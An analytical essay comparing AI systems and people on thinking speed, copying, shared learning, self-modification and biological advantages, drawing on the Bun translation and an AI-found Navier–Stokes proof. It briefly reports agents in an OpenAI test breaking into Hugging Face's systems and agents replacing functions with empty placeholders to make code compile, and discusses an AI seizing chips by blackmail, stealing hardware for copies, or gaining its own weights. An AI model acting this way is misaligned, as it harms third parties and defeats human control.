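Researchers rarely record how long both an AI system and skilled people take to do the same task. METR's time horizons don't provide this comparison, since they are based only on how long people take. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer. Per word, the AI systems wrote more than 500 times as fast as the human debaters, but the conversations still took minutes because a person had to read and reply.

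In other cases, only the machine's time is known. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A single model writing 100 tokens a second would need about 14 hours to output that many lines, assuming ten tokens a line, so most of the two weeks probably went to other work, such as reasoning and testing. A human team is unlikely to have been able to match this, but no team was timed on the same job, so the speed-up is unknown.

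### Ten bits a second

Words per minute measure only language, so Zheng and Meister estimated how many bits of information people process per second in a wider range of tasks, including memory, games and movement. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

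Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft manage about 10 bits a second. The senses gather around a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister can't explain why so little of this affects what people do.

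The figure of 10 bits a second for human behaviour is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" lists rates from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It also lists 39 for speech, three times the 13 calculated from narration. The higher estimate probably makes less allowance for how predictable speech is.

Critics object more to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a trip. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, measured ten times a second.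 That calculation wrongly treats every joint as moving independently and unpredictably. Zheng and Meister would also reply that they count only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a key slightly harder doesn't raise the rate.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by treating the estimate as a sound measure of deliberate choice but a poor measure of everything a nervous system does. The 10 bits cover only the choices a skilled cuber makes, perhaps a few turns a second, while the spinal cord, the hands and the cube handle the details. Conversation works similarly, since a few words can call up a large body of shared knowledge. Sauerbrei largely agrees, and found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

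By the same calculation as for the typist, a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits a second, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode produces up to about 2,800. The comparison is rough because much of a model's output may be padding or wrong, whereas the human figures come from people performing a task correctly. Still, it suggests that AI systems are already tens to hundreds of times faster than people at work made up of deliberate choices expressed in symbols. The 10-bit figure leaves out most of what people do when they catch a ball or cross a crowded room, so it can't be used to judge whether people or AI systems would do better at such tasks.

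People also pursue one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one after another, though examining them all at once would be a great advantage. Computers don't have this restriction. Sotala notes that computing power has grown mainly by adding processors that work in parallel, which would not necessarily make a mind faster but could let it follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations before deciding.

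### What a very fast mind would wait for

Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is a brain simulated in software on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, he writes that at 10,000 times human speed, such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

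Bostrom then imagines this mind, at the lower speed, watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup would seem to drift towards the carpet for several hours while the friend slowly began to look dismayed. The mind could order a new cup, read some scientific papers and take a nap before the old one broke. Several hours is an overestimate for a one-metre fall, which takes just under half a second and would feel to such a mind like an hour and a quarter. Thinking faster would also not make the new cup arrive any sooner.

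Most things that depend on the physical world would seem very slow to this mind. A 15-word sentence spoken by a friend would seem to last nearly 16 hours. A signal takes at least a sixth of a second to travel from London to Sydney and back through optical fibre, which would feel like almost half an hour. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would seem to take four and a half months to do so. A computer chip takes about three months to manufacture, which would feel like some 2,500 years.

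Receiving instructions would also be slow. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents divide up work, puts the limit on what a person can tell an agent at about 20 bits a second, the rate of speech. It does not set such a low limit on what an agent can tell a person, because the agent can present its results as diagrams, which people take in much faster than prose. An AI system that had to consult a person about every decision would therefore lose most of its speed, which is one reason companies want people consulted less often.

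The same delays would limit the "speed explosion" Sotala describes, in which digital researchers design a faster computer, move onto it and design the next one sooner. If the first design takes two years and each new computer doubles their speed, the designs take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and an infinite series of improvements fits into four years. But if each computer also takes a year to build, the pace levels off at one doubling a year. This would still be very fast by the standards of most industries, but it would leave people time to react.

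### The bottleneck formula

How much faster thinking speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project is thinking. Sotala quotes the standard formula, published by Gene Amdahl in 1967 for programs that can run only partly in parallel. It also fits projects in which only the thinking gets faster:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original time spent thinking, and k is the factor by which thinking speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times as fast. If thinking took only 50 of the 100 days, the project would take 50.5 days, which is about twice as fast.

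| Share of thinking (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time at human speed and the rest is waiting, faster thinking can speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). Bostrom describes a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. On a project that is half waiting, it would finish almost no sooner than a mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person. If waiting made up only a thousandth of the project, it would finish in about a tenth of the time the slower mind would need.

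The strongest objection to this reasoning is that a faster thinker may not do the same work in the same way. Sotala cites John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. Similarly, an AI system could spend the months an experiment takes analysing the last one, simulating alternatives and choosing the next experiment more carefully, so it would need fewer experiments.

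If better planning divides the waiting time by a second factor, m, the speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − f)/m + f/k). With f = 0.5, k = 100 and m = 4, it rises from 2 to about 7.7, more than increasing k alone could achieve. The dispute over physical bottlenecks is therefore largely about the size of m, which varies by field. Engineers already replace many tests of circuits and aircraft with simulation because they know the equations well. Nobody can yet simulate a cell, let alone a patient, accurately enough to do without the test. Some trials also have a minimum length that planning cannot reduce. For example, a trial must run for five years to show that a drug keeps patients alive that long, even if the first candidate works.

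Recent achievements fit this pattern. Nearly every AI achievement that Genewein and colleagues list is in mathematics or software, where a computer can test an idea at once. The biomedical item is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and laboratories still have to test its proposals. This evidence is only suggestive, because the list illustrates what developers can do with more computing power and does not survey all fields.

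Human projects are delayed by people's schedules as well as by physical processes. Work stops at weekends, while a manager is on holiday, or until a committee meets. An organisation run by AI systems could avoid most of these delays internally, so an estimate that treats all the waiting in human projects as unavoidable would understate how much time it might save. It would still have to wait for any regulators, suppliers and customers who were human.

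### Fast and slow contests

Cyber operations have very few physical delays. An attacker can send a request, see the result within a fraction of a second, and then try something else. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which AI systems found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The systems also confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs, so defenders gain from speed too. But the owners of millions of machines must test and install each repair, and attackers have the advantage until they do.

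People gave up competing on speed in trading long ago, because exchanges match orders far faster than anyone can read them. Zheng and Meister expect this to happen more widely, and think people should stay out of places where machines are faster, as snails should stay off a highway. But people still own most of the money that trading programs move, and they write the rules of the exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too far. StarCraft tournaments similarly limit programs that play against people to a rate of actions that people can sustain. The operator of an exchange or a tournament can impose a speed limit, but the internet has no single operator who could do the same.

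Speed gives an AI system only a partial advantage in persuasion. It can write a campaign in minutes and hold many conversations at once, so it can reach large numbers of people and answer their objections immediately. But each person still reads at a few hundred words a minute and votes on a fixed date, so the system's speed doesn't make people change their minds sooner.

Work in chip manufacturing, biology and construction is much slower. A chip plant takes years to build, crops need a season to grow, and concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength. In these fields, a very fast mind might work only a few times faster than people until it had better tools. People face the same delays, but the delays keep a lead in thinking from becoming an equally large lead in factories, medicines or weapons.

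The slowness of physical construction protects people less if an AI system that wins in faster contests, such as trading, can take over what others have already built. Building an industrial base from nothing takes decades however fast the builder thinks, but existing plants can change owners in an afternoon. An AI system that needed chips would not have to wait years for a new plant if it could earn enough to buy the output of existing ones, or persuade or blackmail the people who run them.

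## Copying, shared learning and self-modification

Running an AI system faster gets more work out of one instance, but its owner can also start more instances. A computer can load the same weights in minutes, and the new instance needs no further training.

### What a copy costs

A company pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs, so almost the whole cost of an additional copy is the computing it uses. If training costs F dollars and computing costs c dollars a year per copy, a company that runs N copies for a year pays F/N + c dollars per copy. If training costs $1 billion and the company runs a million copies, training adds only $1,000 to the cost of each.

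Humans, unlike digital minds, must each be educated separately. Sotala notes that a child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive. When he wrote, raising a child to age 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000. A country that wants a million more engineers has to pay for each of them and wait about twenty years. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital populations to change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations would in several centuries. A digital population could keep growing as long as its work paid for new hardware.

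Copies also work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. N copies that each work k times as fast as a person therefore do the work of about 4.2 × N × k employees. A thousand copies would do the work of 4,200 employees at human speed, and of 42,000 at ten times human speed.

In practice, raising either N or k uses more of the same supply of computers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a faster mind needs more hardware, citing an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling the speed would at first take nearly double the hardware. An owner with a fixed stock of chips can therefore run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, but would get about as much work done either way. The formula also assumes that every copy is as good as an employee, always has something useful to do and never repeats another copy's work.

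### Two large projects

The translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust allows a rough check of the formula, because Bun's developer, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic, estimated how long people would have needed. He writes on Bun's website that he ran up to 64 instances of Claude at once for 11 days. With k = 1, the formula equates 64 instances with 269 employees, who would put in about 420 working weeks in that time. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 156 working weeks in total. On his estimate, each instance achieved about 37% as much per hour as an engineer, although it wrote roughly ten times as fast as an average typist.

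Much of the difference went into checking. For each instance that wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner's estimate is a guess, and his employer sells Claude. But even if three engineers could have done the job in six months, the copies would still have finished about 16 times sooner. The Rust version also works. The programmer Simon Willison found traces of it in Anthropic's own coding tool, listing 563 file names as evidence, and concluded that it runs on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

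OpenAI used far more copies on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Mathematicians had failed to answer this question for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. By the formula, with k = 1, the agents put in about 22,000 working weeks, or about 420 years of one mathematician's time.

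| | Bun translation | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at once | up to 64 | about 10,000 |
| Duration | 11 days | 88 hours |
| Tokens written | 690 million | about 130 billion |
| Cost at public prices | about $165,000 | about $6.5 million, for writing alone |
| Cost per instance-hour | about $10 | about $7 |
| Working weeks by the formula (k = 1) | about 420 | about 22,000 |

The second cost figure is an extrapolation. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes work accounts for 130 billion of those tokens. The agents ran on a newer internal model whose costs are unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives also spoke of "millions of dollars".

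A copy that runs nonstop at about $10 an hour costs about $85,000 a year. That is cheap for the working hours of 4.2 employees, but a million such copies would cost $85 billion a year, so money and chips limit the number of copies long before the copying process does.

A digital mind might also steal the hardware to run its copies. Sotala estimated that such a mind could put 12,000 copies of itself on other people's personal computers, even if it were no better at hacking than the best malware authors. He assumed much more powerful home computers and a fairly small mind. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights fills two terabytes of memory, about sixty times what a well-equipped home computer has, so it would have to break into data centres instead.

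### Why returns diminish

Large groups lose time to coordination. Two minutes into the main stage of the Bun project, one instance set aside unfinished changes in a folder that all the instances shared, another brought them back, and a further command discarded unsaved work. Giving every instance its own folder would have prevented this, but the machine lacked the disk space. Sumner banned the commands and later divided the work among four folders, with 16 instances in each.

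The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. Sixty-four agents form 2,016 pairs, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. OpenAI kept this manageable by splitting its agents into groups that could not talk to each other. Within a group, each agent sent only about three messages an hour, or one for about every 48,000 tokens it wrote. The researchers periodically used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

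Identical copies are also likely to try the same things. If each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99% for five thousand. But if there is a 50% chance that the problem needs an idea the model can't produce, there is at least a 50% chance that every copy fails, however many attempts they make. OpenAI tried to reduce this overlap by encouraging its groups to take different approaches and by asking some for a proof and others for a disproof.

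Economists often model diminishing returns by making output proportional to N^a, where a is less than one. If a were 0.5, ten thousand copies would achieve only as much as a hundred copies that lost nothing to overlap or coordination. Nobody knows the right value for AI agents. OpenAI reports that nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. That problem was easier, so the two results don't show how much a hundredfold increase in agents helped.

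People can be the bottleneck too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of far larger ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the size of those larger companies as 100,000 people. Yet according to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that the total output of Anthropic's researchers at least doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. A company can remove the bottleneck by having people check less. Sumner, for example, inspected only samples of a million new lines and relied on automatic tests and AI reviewers for the rest.

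Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect AI groups to lose less efficiency to coordination than human groups. Companies have layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Sotala adds that people in large groups are tempted to let others do the work, and that copies without self-interest would not be.

That second advantage depends on the copies having the same aims, which identical weights don't guarantee. Sumner used separate instances to write and review code because he found that an instance, like a human author, is biased towards accepting what it has written. The reviewers saw only the changes and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. The copies had the same weights but acted differently because they had different instructions and information. This was useful here, but it shows that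 copies don't automatically act as one agent.

### How large the population could become

Genewein and colleagues estimate the future number of AI instances from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make the same computing go about three times as far. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. After ten years at that rate, companies could run ten billion instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive now.

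Of the three trends, growth in investment is the least likely to last. Growing 2.5 times a year for a decade would increase annual spending about 9,500-fold, from $100 billion to about $950 trillion, roughly eight times what the world now produces in a year. Spending could reach that level only if AI first made the economy grow explosively. If investment grew at the present rate for five years and then levelled off while the other two trends continued, the total increase would be about a hundredth of the headline figure.

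Genewein and colleagues also estimate that, without any growth in investment, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A task that costs $1 billion now would then cost just under $1,000, and a million copies of a current AI system would cost about as much to run as one does now. The projection still assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace for a decade, and they stress that both rates are uncertain.

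More capable models may need much more computing. If effective compute grew tenfold a year but each year's best model needed five times as much to run, the number of copies of the best model would only double annually. Over ten years, that would be about a thousandfold increase, compared with ten billionfold if the compute needed per copy stayed constant. Companies may also use much of the new computing for research and simulations. Huge populations are therefore most plausible for models of today's ability. These could do a great deal of routine work, but in a contest such as cyber defence they would face newer models, and their numbers might not make up for their lower ability.

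### Hinton's two kinds of computation

Copies can also learn together, which was one of Hinton's reasons for changing his mind about AI. He set out the argument in a May 2023 public lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarises in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

Digital computers keep software separate from hardware. Manufacturers make chips so precisely that a program gives the same results on any of them, but this takes a lot of energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts this with a machine that, like a brain, computes with analogue signals at very low power and learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. What such a machine learns is useful only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails, so Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. A younger machine can acquire the knowledge only by learning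 to imitate the older one's outputs. He compares this to education, which he calls slow and painful.

Digital copies can share what they learn directly. Suppose that N copies start with the same weights and each studies different data. Training works out for each copy how every weight should change to improve its answers. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result:

new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

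Here Δ₁ is the change computed from the first copy's data, and so on. If a weight is 0.50 and the changes for three copies are +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average is +0.02 and all three copies move to 0.52. With the simplest training method, this is the same step that a single copy would take after processing all the data. The copies remain identical, so they can repeat the process any number of times. Hinton argues that this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

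Averaging works only if the copies have the same architecture, start from the same weights and combine their changes often. Copies that train separately for too long may make changes that cancel out. Models from rival companies can't use averaging, so they have to learn from each other's outputs, as Hinton's mortal machines do.

Genewein and colleagues mention that instances could also share experience by recording everything one of them sees and does and training others on the recording. But they caution that watching somebody else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide. For example, if a driver brakes because of something outside the camera's view, the recording doesn't show the reason.

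People can also pass on more of their knowledge before they die than Hinton's contrast suggests. A surgeon's feel for tissue dies with her, but others can still read her published results, and each generation can build on what earlier ones wrote down. His argument is strongest for skills that nobody can put into words. It also concerns the total amount a population can learn. Brains learn much more from each example than digital models do.

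### Thirteen thousand years of speech

A simple calculation makes the difference in speed between human and digital communication look enormous. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 16 trillion bits. Zheng and Meister's survey gives 39 bits a second as the higher of two rates for human speech. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to recite the weights without a break. A fast data-centre link carrying 400 billion bits a second would need 40 seconds to send them.

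The comparison overstates machines' advantage in several ways. Engineers can often store the same weights in 4 bits each with little loss, so not every bit in the file is knowledge. Storing them this way would cut the recital to about 3,200 years. Sending all the weights also repeats everything the recipient already has, while a teacher explains only what is new. And people can convey a lot in a few words by relying on knowledge they share. "Use a palladium catalyst" contains a few dozen bits at most, but it may save another chemist months of work.

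A fairer comparison would count only what one copy has newly learned. Developers often store a new skill as a small add-on to a model, made up of perhaps 100 million 16-bit numbers. Reciting these would take about 16 months, while sending them over the same link would take four thousandths of a second. The machine is still vastly faster, but only at sharing knowledge that is already in numerical form. A fast link does not shorten the time it takes to acquire that knowledge.

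### What deployed systems learn from use

Hinton's mechanism operates while developers train a model, and they normally switch it off before release. Genewein and colleagues describe current training as producing a model with frozen parameters, meaning that its weights no longer change. If one copy works out how to repair a customer's database, the other copies do not get better at it. That copy will not remember the repair in its next conversation either, unless other software saves a note.

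Deployed systems adapt in more limited ways. A model can use whatever is in its current conversation, including corrections. It can also search stored notes, documents and programs, including material that other instances may have added. Companies can collect what their systems produce and use it to train the next model, so experience affects the weights after a delay. Genewein and colleagues compare the way such material accumulates to human culture. But they list learning continuously from experience among the abilities researchers are still trying to add, and report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is not enough for human-level AGI without such additions.

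The Navier–Stokes project shows how shared learning worked at the frontier in September 2026. The agents exchanged text with a tool that collected their ideas. When a small group solved the problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers added that solution to the instructions of the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They also moved the agents to a further trained version of the model during the project, though OpenAI doesn't claim this version had learned from the agents' work.

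OpenAI's account also touches on the slower route through training data. The project began after its researchers heard a rumour about work by Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the dispute over who deserved credit as part of a wider controversy over the result. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it is possible, though unlikely, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If a company can't rule this out, what one user teaches a model might reach every copy of a later model without anybody planning it.

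So far, copies in use share knowledge mainly as people do, by writing things down for others to read. They read far faster than people, and a note can reach ten thousand of them at once, but text conveys conclusions better than skills. Developers have reasons to keep the weights frozen, since further training can make a model forget what it knew, and a model that changes every day is no longer the one they tested. Anyone who solved these problems would gain much of the advantage Hinton described, because the hardware for averaging already exists.

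### Editing, backup and upgrade

Since a model is a file, its owner can save a copy before a risky change and restore it if the change goes badly. A school that tries a new teaching method on a child can't undo the effects this way. Sotala describes how a digital mind could test modifications on thousands or even millions of copies of itself, delete those that got worse and keep the best.

Digital minds can also specialise faster than people. Genewein and colleagues imagine a company that trains one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience, makes as many copies as customers want, and halts them when demand falls. Nothing permanent is lost, whereas people in a shrinking profession are left with years of training they can no longer use. Upgrades are just as quick, since an owner can immediately replace a deleted mind with one of the newest edition, as Shulman and Bostrom point out.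 OpenAI did something close to this when it moved its agents to a newer model partway through their work.

Sotala also expected digital minds to benefit from better algorithms for their own thinking. He cited a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. People benefited from those algorithms by using computers, but they can't install better algorithms in their own brains.

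Editing a digital mind is difficult in practice because developers can change any weight but rarely know what a particular one contributes. Most changes therefore come from further training on examples of the desired behaviour, which can have side effects that tests miss. Sotala suggests that if minds prove too complicated to understand, developers or the minds themselves could still search systematically through similar designs, but progress would be slower. He also warns that a mind able to alter its own motives might make itself believe that it was succeeding, or change its goals by accident.

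Backups also have limits. A restored copy lacks whatever the original learned after the backup, needs a computer to run on, and doesn't regain any money, customers or position the original lost. At present, the power to copy, edit and restore AI systems belongs mostly to companies rather than to the systems, so it is as much a tool for controlling AI as an advantage AI has over people. That would change if a system gained access to its own weights and enough hardware to use them.

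Genewein and colleagues distinguish three routes to recursive self-improvement: better designs, better accumulated knowledge and tools, and a better division of labour. They compare the first with genetic evolution, which has been so slow in people that most of our recent progress came from the other two. AI systems could improve in all three ways at once. But each round of improvement requires a way to tell whether the new version is better. Nobody has a reliable test for general intelligence above the human level, and Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might stall or go wrong without one.

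### Errors that every copy shares

A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy. If one reviewer in a hundred misses a certain mistake, two independent reviewers both miss it only once in ten thousand cases. But if both reviewers are copies of a model that cannot recognise the mistake, both will miss it every time. Copies also share weaknesses to attack, so a player who learns the trick that defeats the Go program KataGo can use it against any copy with the same weights.

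The Bun project had errors of this kind. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program, instances began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. The translated program also contained 19 known faults that the reviewers had missed, most of which came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the finished Rust program omitted a check that always runs in Zig, along with a necessary step inside that check.

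Corrections spread as easily as errors. One change to the instructions ended the use of placeholders within a few hours, faster than any employer could break 64 people of a bad habit.

Copies can also fail together because they depend on the same infrastructure. In the Bun project, one slow search could block the machine's disk for minutes and hold up everything that depended on it. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that instances with common weights, training systems and computers may all fail at once, but they don't measure how often this happens.

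During a test at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were in contact with one another, so the incident doesn't show how often copies acting independently would go wrong in the same way. But about 500 did not take part, which suggests that even closely related agents don't all behave alike.

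People share faults too. A company's staff may all have learned the same mistaken method, but their histories differ, so at least one of them is likely to notice the mistake. The owner of an AI population has to supply such variety deliberately. In both of the large projects, an independent check partly served this purpose. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and Bun already had an automatic test suite, written in a third language, that makes more than a million checks.

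Where no such check exists, an owner could use several unrelated models, so that one can catch mistakes another misses. But unrelated models can't average their weight changes, so the owner would lose some shared learning.

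## What biology still does better, and whether people can keep up

The digital advantages of AI systems depend on electricity, training data and hardware that only factories can make. A human body needs little of any of these. The third premise, that humans will be unable to close the gap, depends partly on how much such biological advantages matter in a contest. It also depends on whether people can improve their position by working with AI, changing their own bodies or uploading their minds into software.

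### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on about 100. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, and a large model needs several of them.

Those chips serve many users at once, so energy per task is a fairer measure. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. A human brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, and the whole body uses it in nine seconds, so a person who takes ten minutes to write a short answer uses more energy than Gemini does on a median prompt. A model that reasons at length or works for hours as an agent uses far more than that median.

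Training adds a large, one-time use of energy. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours. A person's brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the run uses as much energy as 68,000 brains do in that time. But divided among a million copies of the model, the training energy is only 240 kilowatt-hours per copy, about 7% of what one brain uses in those twenty years.

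Machines are also becoming more efficient, unlike brains. Google said the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year since 2023, though some of the drop comes from competition between sellers.

The analogue hardware Hinton called "mortal" could in principle save much more energy, but in his view nobody could exactly copy what it had learned. In *Hinton*, the LessWrong writer the gears to ascension (2023) thinks Hinton exaggerates the problem, because engineers could scan such a chip and train a second one to imitate it, and the result might be close enough. A commenter on the post doubted that anybody would want such a machine unless it were several orders of magnitude cheaper than an ordinary one.

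### Learning from few examples

Children hear roughly 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times as many.

Children also learn from what they see and touch, so counting words understates how much data they get. At Zheng and Meister's figure of a billion bits a second, a child's senses gather about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ bits in 13 years of waking life, about 450 times as much as Qwen3's training text contains at 17 bits a token. But most of this is repetition. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimates that only ten million bits a second leave the retina, and at that rate the child gets about 4.5 times as much data as the model. Children born blind also learn to speak without hearing vastly more speech than sighted children do. Evolution probably explains much of the difference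 between children and models, since a child starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped for hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts with random weights.

Slow communication may even have helped people understand the world. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, compact models of it because they can take in and express so little information. A machine that can exchange data freely needs such models less and might never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these human models, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this is enough.

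It is hard to tell whether AI models are catching up with people at learning from little data. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, but they usually lose that ability when the conversation ends. Developers have mostly made models more capable by finding or generating more data, so these improvements don't show that models need less of it.

### Hands, healing and reproduction

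People find buttoning a shirt easier than multiplying large numbers, but buttoning uses more of the nervous system's resources. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises a comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. The skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch sensors.

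Industrial robots are stronger than people and repeat movements more accurately, but they have trouble with soft, tangled or unfamiliar objects. Research robots can now fold laundry and clear tables, using methods borrowed from language models, so the gap in skill is narrowing, though there is no agreed measure of dexterity to show how fast. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, roughly one for every 770 human workers. The total had grown 9% in a year. At that rate, it doubles every eight years, whereas effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year.

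Once a robot does acquire a skill, its training can serve every robot of the same design, because their hands are nearly the same. Jiang's account of human skill helps explain why people lack this advantage. A pianist's ability depends on the shape of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting her own mistakes, so her brain activity would be of little use in another person's head.

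Bodies also repair themselves. A broken arm heals in two or three months. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software can route work around a failed chip, but a technician still has to replace it.

People can also make more people from food alone. New AI hardware requires chip plants that cost billions of dollars, and the most advanced plants rely on machines that only one company, ASML, makes. But human reproduction is slow. The world's population grew by only about 2% a year at its fastest, in the 1960s, while investment in AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

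### Which advantages matter in a contest

The brain's energy efficiency gives people little advantage over an AI system with plenty of electricity. A 700-watt chip uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, which costs 14 cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Even an AI system that needed ten such chips would use $1.40 of electricity an hour, far less than a skilled worker earns. Energy would matter more in a blockade, on an overloaded grid or for robots that run on batteries.

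The ability to learn from few examples matters in situations that offer few, such as an unprecedented war or the first week of a new epidemic. AI systems can make up for slow learning in chess or programming by practising millions of times, and every copy can use the result. Nobody can practise that way for such a war or epidemic, and simulation would help only if somebody already understood the situation well enough to simulate it.

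Manual skill gives people control over anything that machines can't yet build, wire or repair, including data centres, but it will lose its value as robots improve. Self-repair and reproduction would matter most if industry collapsed. A farming village could survive for generations while the world's chips gradually failed. But most people depend on industry for food and water, so a collapse that stopped AI would also kill a great many of them. These abilities make people hard to wipe out, but they don't help anyone match an AI system's output while industry still works.

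### Human-computer chess

Chess was the first field in which people tried to keep pace with stronger machines by working with them. Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, proposed a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. He played the first such match in 1998, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and it ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but he lost much of his advantage once machines could catch both players' tactical mistakes.

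In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which position. For some years people cited the result as a model for how humans could work with AI.

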